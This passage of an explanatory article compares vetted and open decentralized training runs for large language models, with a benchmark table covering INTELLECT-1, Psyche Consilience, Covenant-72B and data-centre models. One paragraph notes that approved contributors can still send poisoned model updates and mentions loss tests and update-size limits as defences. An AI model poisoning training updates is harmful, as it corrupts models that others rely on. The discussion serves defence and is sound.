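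The dispute between the two developers made the network cheaper to attack, at least for a while, without any change in the protocol or the validators' behaviour. TAO fell by 15 per cent within two hours, from $338 to $285, and recovered only to $294 that evening, so a majority of the stake cost less to buy.

### Runs that vet their contributors

A coordinator can avoid most of these problems by choosing who takes part. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained over the internet by approved contributors only, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, also used an approved list. In the Covenant-72B paper, Lidin and colleagues tested both models alongside their own and two from conventional data centres. The tests included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text.

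| Model | Who could contribute | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved nodes | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Psyche Consilience | Approved nodes | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | One data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
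| LLaMA-2-70B | One data centre | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

The table does not show that open runs produce better models than vetted ones, because Covenant-72B is much larger than INTELLECT-1, the training data differ, and Lidin and colleagues describe Consilience as an ongoing run. The fairest comparison is between Covenant-72B and the two data-centre models of similar size. Covenant-72B does slightly better than they do on exam questions and slightly worse on text continuation.

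A vetted run has less need for ratings, assigned texts or stake, because a contributor that cheats loses its place and cannot return under a new name. The coordinator also knows whom to ask when an update looks wrong. But, as with Tertulino and colleagues' licensed hospitals, approval does not stop a member from sending poisoned updates, either deliberately or because someone has broken into its machines, so a vetted run would still benefit from a loss test and a limit on the size of each update. It also depends on the coordinator, who can exclude anyone for any reason.

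For large models, open and permissioned training runs have differed less in number of participants than one might expect. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 nodes at once, with 112 processors in total. Covenant-72B, the open run, averaged about 17 contributors per round, and only owners of eight B200s could join. A coordinator could have checked all 70 of its identities by hand in a few weeks. Openness mattered less for the amount of computing power than for letting people contribute without Covenant AI's permission.
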